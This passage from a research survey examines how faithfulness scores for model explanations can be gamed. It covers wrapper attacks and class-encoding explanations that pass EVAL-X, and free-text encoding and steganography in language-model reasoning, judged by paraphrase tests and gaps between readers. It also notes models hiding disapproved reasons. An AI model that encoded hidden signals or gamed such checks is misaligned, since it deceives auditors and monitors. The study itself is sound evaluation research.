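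On movie reviews, with explanations taken from the model's attention weights, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations on the original reviews. Randomly highlighted words had a combined score of 0.77 with the wrapper, while LIME had 0.37 without it. The scores fell short of the maximum mainly because the second network sometimes misclassified the type of text it received.

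This attack wraps the task model, which an explainer trained against a fixed task model can't do. Both scores are correct for the wrapped model as defined, so the attack doesn't rely on misestimation. It matters when one party supplies both the model and its explanations, as a company under audit might, or when a single network performs the task and explains its outputs, and training can change how it responds to fragments.

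A party that can't alter the model can still exploit the choice of settings for the score. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that the evaluator has to choose at least three settings for scores of this kind, and that it is hard to tell whether a score reflects the explanation or the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

### Two codes that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues attacked EVAL-X with explanations that encode the predicted class. They ran the task model on a movie review to get its prediction, then used one of two methods to choose words that conveyed it.

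The first method used word counts. It divided each word's frequency in training reviews of one class by its frequency in those of the other. The explanation consisted of the words in the review being explained that had the highest ratios for the predicted class. The method required no access to the evaluator.

The second used the evaluator directly to search the review for any single word that the evaluator would assign to the predicted class. When the evaluator was unavailable, four copies trained with different random seeds voted instead.

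Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation method as caught if the evaluator's accuracy fell below about 83 percent, which is 10 percent less than the 92.5 percent it reached on full reviews. The table shows the evaluator's accuracy by explanation length in tokens.

| Tokens shown | Chosen by word counts | Chosen by four evaluator copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
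| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The word-count code passed at ten tokens or more, but only narrowly. Its accuracy varied across five evaluators with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so it would probably have failed with some of them. The voting code passed consistently only at 50 tokens or more. With direct access to the evaluator, one token was always enough, and accuracy matched the full 92.5 percent.

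Puli and colleagues reply that only the best EVAL-X score excludes encoding. An encoder that reaches 83.7 percent accuracy when the full review reaches 92.5 doesn't contradict their theorem. The theorem also concerns log-probability, while the table reports accuracy. Even in the coin example, accuracy could not distinguish the encoder from the best explanation.

The word-count code works as an attack without any misestimation. In a negative review, it shows the ten words most typical of negative reviews. An ideal evaluator would also take these words as signs of a negative review, because they are real evidence. The encoding consists of leaving out the words that point the other way.

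An explainer with direct access to the evaluator does exploit its errors. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points with one token and by 12.5 with ten when the four copies replaced the evaluator, so around a tenth of the accuracy came from quirks of that evaluator. The rest could still include errors that all the copies share, since they were trained on the same reviews in the same way. But the word-count code reached similar accuracy at ten tokens without using any evaluator, so most of the 2023 result probably comes from the gap between a good score and the best one, which a more accurate evaluator would not close.

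### Direct search on a score

If optimizing a score ruins it, searching directly for the highest-scoring explanation should give bad explanations. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tried this with comprehensiveness and sufficiency on short movie reviews. Each explanation ranked the words, and they averaged each score over every cutoff in the ranking, from no words to all of them. A typical sentence has 19 words, which gives too many rankings to try them all, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

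The search reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random rankings. It took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. It was also tested on four related scores that it hadn't optimized. It did best on one of them, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction flips, and was competitive on two others. Random rankings did best on the fourth, and Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in that score.

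Zhou and Shah also looked for signs that the search was exploiting the model. A word might rank high only because removing it from one odd fragment changes the output, and a ranking built that way should lose its advantage after a slight shuffle. To test this, they added random noise to the ranks. The search's rankings worsened slightly faster than the others on two scores but stayed ahead even after heavy shuffling. They conclude that the search overfits the model only slightly, if at all.

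In a further test, they randomized the labels, inserted words or sentences that revealed the new labels, and retrained the model. The model had to rely on the inserted text, so the correct explanation was known. Both the search and LIME found single inserted words every time. When only one class received an inserted sentence, the search recovered 92 percent of its words and LIME recovered 84 percent. When both classes received one, the search recovered 67 percent and LIME 72 percent.

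These results are good evidence that optimizing a score doesn't have to produce nonsense, at least for a modest search on short texts. They are weaker evidence about encoding, which Zhou and Shah did not measure. Their search maximizes the model's confidence in the class it predicted, so it favors words that support that class over words that oppose it, much as the word-count code does. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that explanations built around the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. An explanation can therefore encode without exploiting any error in the model.

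### Search on each input and training an explainer

If the evaluator is frozen, a favorable result for search should carry over to trained explainers in one respect. When each explanation's score depends only on its own input, no explainer can reach a higher average than a perfect search on every input. A developer could then measure the worst case by search, without training an explainer.

Practical searches are imperfect, though, and a trained explainer can beat them, as Schinagl and colleagues found on deletion. A search can use a flaw that affects only one sentence, whereas a trained explainer has to learn flaws that recur across many inputs, such as a word that an evaluator always treats as praise. Recurring flaws are more serious because they persist on new data. If the evaluator is trained alongside the explainer, the two can also develop a shared code, which can't happen when a separate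 search is run on each input against a frozen evaluator.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion score directly and then examines the computation inside the task model, since neither insertion nor deletion constrains how the model arrives at its output. A set of pixels may restore the right answer through a different internal computation from the one the model performs on the full image. Calculating the score exactly instead of estimating it would not remove this concern, which is about how the score is defined.

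*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) optimizes explanations for one faithfulness measure at a time and checks the others. Gains on one measure did not consistently carry over to the others. Optimizing for a measure that inserts mistakes into the model's reasoning changed the score on a second measure, which cuts the reasoning short, by −0.002 (interval −0.042 to 0.036). In one case, even the optimized measure did not reliably improve. Because the optimization was this weak, the results can't show whether a score would withstand a stronger explainer.

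*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that some measures of language models' self-explanations can be gamed, and warns against training on them directly. For instance, if a test inserts adjectives and adverbs, a model could score well by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs. A model might also learn to explain itself faithfully except where human graders would disapprove of its real reasons.

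### An experiment that would decide it

No one appears to have published the most direct test, training explainers of increasing capacity against one fixed evaluator and measuring encoding with a separate one. In the nearest existing result, REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST dropped seven points when a separate evaluator scored it. That is a single measurement, and nobody knows whether the gap would widen with a larger explainer or more training.

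The test should start with data whose exact probabilities are known, such as the coins, so that researchers can calculate the estimation error. They would train an evaluator on random masks, freeze it, and train explainers against it, from very small to very large. A thorough search on each input would serve as the strongest explainer. For each explainer, they would record the frozen evaluator's score, the exact score and the amount of encoding. If the guarantee survives, the two scores should rise together and encoding should stay near zero. If it fails, the frozen evaluator's score should keep rising while the exact score levels off or falls.

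On real data, a second evaluator must replace the exact one. It should have a different architecture and learn from different examples, because two networks trained alike are likely to share errors. Repeating the runs with better-trained evaluators would show how quickly the explainer's advantage shrinks, and whether it follows the square-root pattern of the noise example. Researchers would also need to run every condition with and without a length limit. With a limit, an explainer may encode because the exact score rewards it, so only the runs without a limit can show that misestimation is the cause.

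## Whether encoding can be told apart from content in free text

The proofs about EVAL-X and STRIPE-X apply to explanations that select inputs. Nobody has an equally exact definition of encoding for free text, where the wording and the choice of facts can both carry information. Researchers can test a text for some kinds of code by rewording it or by giving it to a reader that took no part in training. Each test misses codes that the other can catch, and neither can show that a text contains no code.

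### Llama 3 and the missing sentence

The measured case closest to free text comes from Puli and colleagues, who had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, explain its judgments of movie reviews by picking out words from them. They generated 10,000 reviews from a template. Each starts with a sentence such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow," followed by either "that is it," which leaves the first sentence unchanged, or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The second sentence is a control-flow input because it decides which adjective describes the movie.

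Under the prompt, Llama 3 had to explain its judgment in as few words as possible while including all the words it had looked at. The prompt's worked examples explained how the second sentence determines which adjective applies. Yet on more than 70 percent of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie and left out the second sentence. For the review above, it selected "hollow", or "resplendent" when the second sentence required a swap.

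Because these explanations are selections of words, Puli and colleagues could score them with STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. They used the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-2 models to estimate both parts of the score. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated encoding was 0.114 nats, so with a penalty weight of 20 the result was

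$$-0.497 - 20 \times 0.114 \approx -2.78.$$

If both parts are exact, an explainer that does not encode cannot score below −0.69. The verdict doesn't depend on the weight being as large as 20, since any weight above about 1.7 would have put Llama 3 below that threshold. Estimation error is also an unlikely cause, because at a weight of 20 the encoding estimate would have to be nearly 12 times too high to produce a false alarm.

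Puli and colleagues had not trained Llama 3 to maximize a fidelity score, so encoding can arise without optimizing for one. The request for few words may have contributed to the encoding, as a length limit led REAL-X to leave out the switching input. The experiment covers one model and one template, so it doesn't show how often newer models encode.

### Why the definition does not carry over

When an explanation selects part of the input, the definition of encoding separates what the explanation shows, such as a coin that landed heads, from the explainer's choice to show it. With free text, we initially know only that the explainer wrote it.

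A natural extension would supply the missing part. For a text $z$, let $T(z)$ be the set of inputs for which everything in $z$ is true. A text would then encode if

$$y \not\perp \mathbb{1}[e(x)=z] \;\big|\; x \in T(z),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[e(x)=z]$ equals 1 when the explainer writes $z$ and 0 otherwise. In the example with three noisy coins, the text "the first coin is heads" encodes whenever showing that coin alone does. The extension also covers codes in the wording. If the explainer writes "landed heads" for one label and "came up heads" for the other, both texts have the same $T(z)$, and the wording gives the label away.

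For most texts, though, nobody can say exactly which inputs belong to $T(z)$. Readers will disagree about which reviews have "a rather cold tone". A text can also be false, as many explanations from natural language autoencoders are, and then $T(z)$ doesn't contain the input the text is supposed to explain. Selections avoid this problem because they copy their values from the input.

A text can also state the answer. "This review is negative" is true only of negative reviews, so once a reader knows the statement is true, the explainer's decision to write it gives no further information. This text does not encode under the extended definition, even though it does not explain the answer.

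Good explanations may also need content that the input lacks. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question about who won a ski event at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A selection can only return phrases from the question, but a useful free-text explanation would state that the year is 2024 and name that year's winner. They point out that such texts can also encode, and they leave it to future work to extend weak and strong detection to free text.

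### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate explanations that give away the answer from those that don't. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, they trained a small language model, the simulator, to predict the task model's output. They randomly withheld either the input or the explanation during training so that the simulator could also predict from either one alone.

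An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation without the input. Let $c_i(x,z)$ be 1 if the simulator is right on example $i$ when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Define $c_i(x)$ and $c_i(z)$ in the same way for the input alone and the explanation alone. The score averages the benefit of the explanation within each group, then averages the two groups with equal weight:

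$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,c_i(z)=k}\big(c_i(x,z)-c_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac12\big(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1\big).$$

Here $k=1$ marks the leaking group, $k=0$ marks the other, and $n_k$ is the number of examples in group $k$. Suppose a task model produces 100 explanations with these results:

| Group | Explanations | Simulator right from input alone | Simulator right with explanation | Gain |
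|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | 30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 10 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 90 | 20 points |

The explanations improve the simulator's accuracy by 20 points overall, but the leakage-adjusted score is $(30-20)/2 = 5$ points. Most of the apparent benefit came from explanations that gave away the answer, and the others misled the simulator.

A complete explanation usually lets the reader work out the answer, so leaking is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85 percent of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97 percent on SNLI. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality depended more on whether an explanation leaked than on its leakage-adjusted score.

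Hase and colleagues also trained explainers toward this goal. They rewarded explanations that helped the simulator when it had the input, and penalized explanations that revealed the output without the input. They trained the simulator alongside the explainer. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1 points on SNLI.

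Stronger training could exploit a gap in the penalty. If the same phrase means "yes" for some questions and "no" for others, it reveals nothing without the question, but a co-trained simulator that has the question could still learn to decode it. The score would then count the code as helpful content, although the experiments give no evidence that this happened.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found more basic problems with the measure when they tested it on yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. The relevant facts, written by people, scored 2.4 points, while a sentence that merely restated the question and its answer scored 13.1. When every explanation ended by stating the answer, all of them leaked it, so the non-leaking group was empty and the score was undefined.

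Jiang and colleagues propose separating leaked content from other content within each explanation. They train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone and note which words it relies on. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible label. The evaluator then learns from all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them. The resulting score is the average gain in log-probability over having no explanation:

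| Explanation | Leakage-adjusted simulatability | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 2.4 points | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | Undefined | 0.119 |
| Restated question and answer | 13.1 points | 0.043 |
| Answer only | Undefined | 0.038 |

This fixes the ranking, and adding the answer to a good explanation barely changes its score. But the method looks for words that predict the label on their own across the whole data set. A code whose meaning depends on the question has no such words, so the method would probably leave it in place. Jiang and colleagues also note that their score doesn't directly check whether an explanation is factually correct.

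### Predicting behavior on changed inputs

Asking the simulator about a different question also keeps an explanation from gaining anything by restating the original answer. In counterfactual simulation training, Hase and Potts did this by removing the cue, such as a professor's opinion, from the original question. They also ran a simulator that received the answer without the reasoning, to measure how much the reasoning helped.

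When a piece of reasoning failed the test, an untrained copy of the task model rewrote it to state whether the cue had influenced the answer. The copy had up to ten attempts to write a version that let the simulator predict correctly, and a successful version became a positive training example.

The gains were large for cues. On SNLI, before training, the simulator detected 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training it detected 87 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. It also improved on kinds of cue that training had not included. It improved little on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, even though Hase and Potts had trained on them directly. A combined measure of hits and false alarms for those cues rose only from 53 to 57 percent.

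Gains were much smaller when another language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about a different entity or reversing "most" and "least". The reasoning's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on SNLI and to 3 on one set of ethics questions. On two other data sets, accuracy improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. A model trained on cues did not improve on these general questions, nor did one trained on the general questions improve on cues.

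In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original one. The task model then had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not seen, and its reasoning often discussed the wrong cue. This kind of score therefore tests an explanation only against the changes the developers choose, and it works poorly when the explainer can't predict them.

Hase and Potts do not report a test for codes. Every question had two options, so the reasoning had to convey only one bit, whether the answer would change. In the published examples, it does this in plain words. On a question about arson, one model writes that it would choose (A) but will defer to a Stanford professor who prefers (B). A test for leakage would flag this sentence because it states what the simulator has to predict, but that is also what an auditor most wants to know.

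The simulator was frozen, so it could not learn a new code. The explainer could still have found a stock phrase that happens to make this simulator predict a changed answer. Such a phrase would also work on new cues and data sets, so good results there don't rule it out. Using the simulator to select training texts adds some pressure toward such phrases. For cues, rewriting almost always succeeded, so the simulator had little to select. For the general questions, 20 to 30 percent of the rewrites still failed after ten attempts, so the simulator had more influence over which texts entered training.

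### Rewording and unfamiliar readers

A direct test for codes in the wording is to have another model paraphrase the explanation, then measure the evaluator's success again. If the explainer used particular phrases or punctuation as signals, success should drop. In the published natural language autoencoder runs, paraphrasing barely lowered the score.

Checking whether performance drops when a text is reworded cannot settle whether the text contains a code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of this test that Anthropic has used on its models' reasoning. Anthropic trained one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version, then compared their performance. If the copy trained on the original does better, the cause may be a code, but the rewording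 may also have dropped genuine steps of the argument. If the two do equally well, there may still be a code that survived the rewording or that the base model did not learn to use.

Even a perfect paraphrase cannot remove information encoded in the choice of which facts to cite. Suppose eight true facts about a patient's record would each pass as an explanation of a diagnosis, and the explainer may cite any one of them. Its choice can carry $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, enough to identify one of eight classes. The paraphrase must keep the cited fact, so all three bits survive. If the explainer may cite two facts, it has 28 pairs to choose from, or about 4.8 bits.

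An honest explainer that cites the most important fact for each patient will also cite different facts for different patients, so variation in the choice of facts doesn't prove a code exists. Requiring the explainer to state all eight facts in a fixed order would close this channel, but the explanations would be longer, and someone would first have to draw up the list.

A reader that took no part in training can expose the eight-fact code. That reader can use only what the cited fact implies about the diagnosis, while the co-trained evaluator can also use what the choice of that fact signals. If the evaluator does much better, the reason may be a code, or the evaluator may just have learned more about the task model. In 2020, Hase and colleagues took the simulator's role on 600 examples and found that people were better at predicting people's answers, while the trained simulator was better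 at predicting the model's. The difference averaged about 13 points. It could come partly from habits of wording that the simulator had learned and partly from its exposure to the model's mistakes.

*FRAME* (2022) points out that the same formula can assess faithfulness when the simulator reading the explanation is a language model, or plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) when the simulator is a person.

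### What only some readers can use

Anwar and colleagues turn the comparison between readers into a measure. Let $U(Y \mid X)$ be the best average result that a group of readers can achieve on a task with the information $X$ alone, and $U(Y \mid X,Z)$ the best they can achieve when they also have the text $Z$. The usable information in the text is the improvement,

$$I = U(Y \mid X,Z) - U(Y \mid X).$$

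If $I_{\text{rec}}$ is the improvement for readers who may know a code and $I_{\text{sen}}$ the improvement for comparable readers who don't, the gap is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives the share of the text's usefulness that depends on knowing the code.

In the eight-fact example with eight equally likely classes, if neither reader has any other information, both are right 12.5 percent of the time without an explanation. With one, the reader who knows the code is always right, an improvement of 87.5 points. If the facts have no bearing on the class, the other reader doesn't improve, so the whole benefit comes from the code. If the cited facts are real evidence and let the other reader reach 50 percent, the gap between the two readers is 50 points, or 57 percent of the first reader's improvement.

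Jethani and colleagues' results for L2X on digits already had this form, with a gap of 84.6 points between the co-trained evaluator and the independent one. The measure extends this comparison to text. It doesn't need a sample of text known to be free of codes, and it doesn't assume that a code looks odd.

The gap between what two readers gain from a text depends on the readers and on the task. In one experiment, the gap was negative because a weaker reader had more to learn from ordinary text than the reader that had written it, and so gained more. In another, Anwar and colleagues gave one reader the original reasoning and the other a copy with garbled words but intact numbers. The gap was close to zero for answering the questions, because the numbers were enough, but large for noticing whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

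The measure also misses signals that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one was accepted. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. The trained model and an untrained reader each predicted the decision from the summaries correctly 88 percent of the time, so the text gave the trained model no advantage. But the summary would mislead a reader about why the applicant was rejected, because it leaves out nationality.

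A free-text explainer can mention only evidence that supports the model's output, much as the explainer for movie reviews showed only the words that supported the predicted class. If a patient's record contains four facts that suggest pneumonia and four that suggest a cold, the explainer can cite one that fits the output. Any reader will then guess the output correctly more often than the full record would justify. This is encoding under the definition for selections, but the gap between readers is zero.

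### Content that does not depend on the evaluator

When an explanation is a selection of input values, the probability of the label given those values is defined even if no one trains an evaluator to estimate it. Free text has no such target, so when two readers disagree about what an explanation conveys, the better reader could be picking up either more of its content or more of its encoding.

Settling whether encoding can be told apart from content would require a definition of legitimate content that doesn't depend on any evaluator. The definition would have to specify which inputs a text is true of, which is the set $T(z)$ in the extended definition, and distinguish giving a reason for the output from just stating the output. Checking whether a reader can infer the answer would not distinguish these two, because good explanations also let the reader infer it.

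Both parts are feasible for restricted kinds of text. One example is the earlier rule that a model refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone can check which prompts contain the word, and running the model on new prompts shows whether the rule holds. The rule also covers other prompts, unlike a statement that the model refused this one. If explainers could write only rules of this kind, using an agreed list of terms, developers could calculate what each text implies about the label and apply the definition of encoding to it.

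The restriction would rule out much of what makes free text useful, such as describing a tone or a line of reasoning that nobody listed in advance. Someone still has to decide which inputs fit those descriptions. If developers hand that decision to a language model, the model becomes another evaluator, and an explainer trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.
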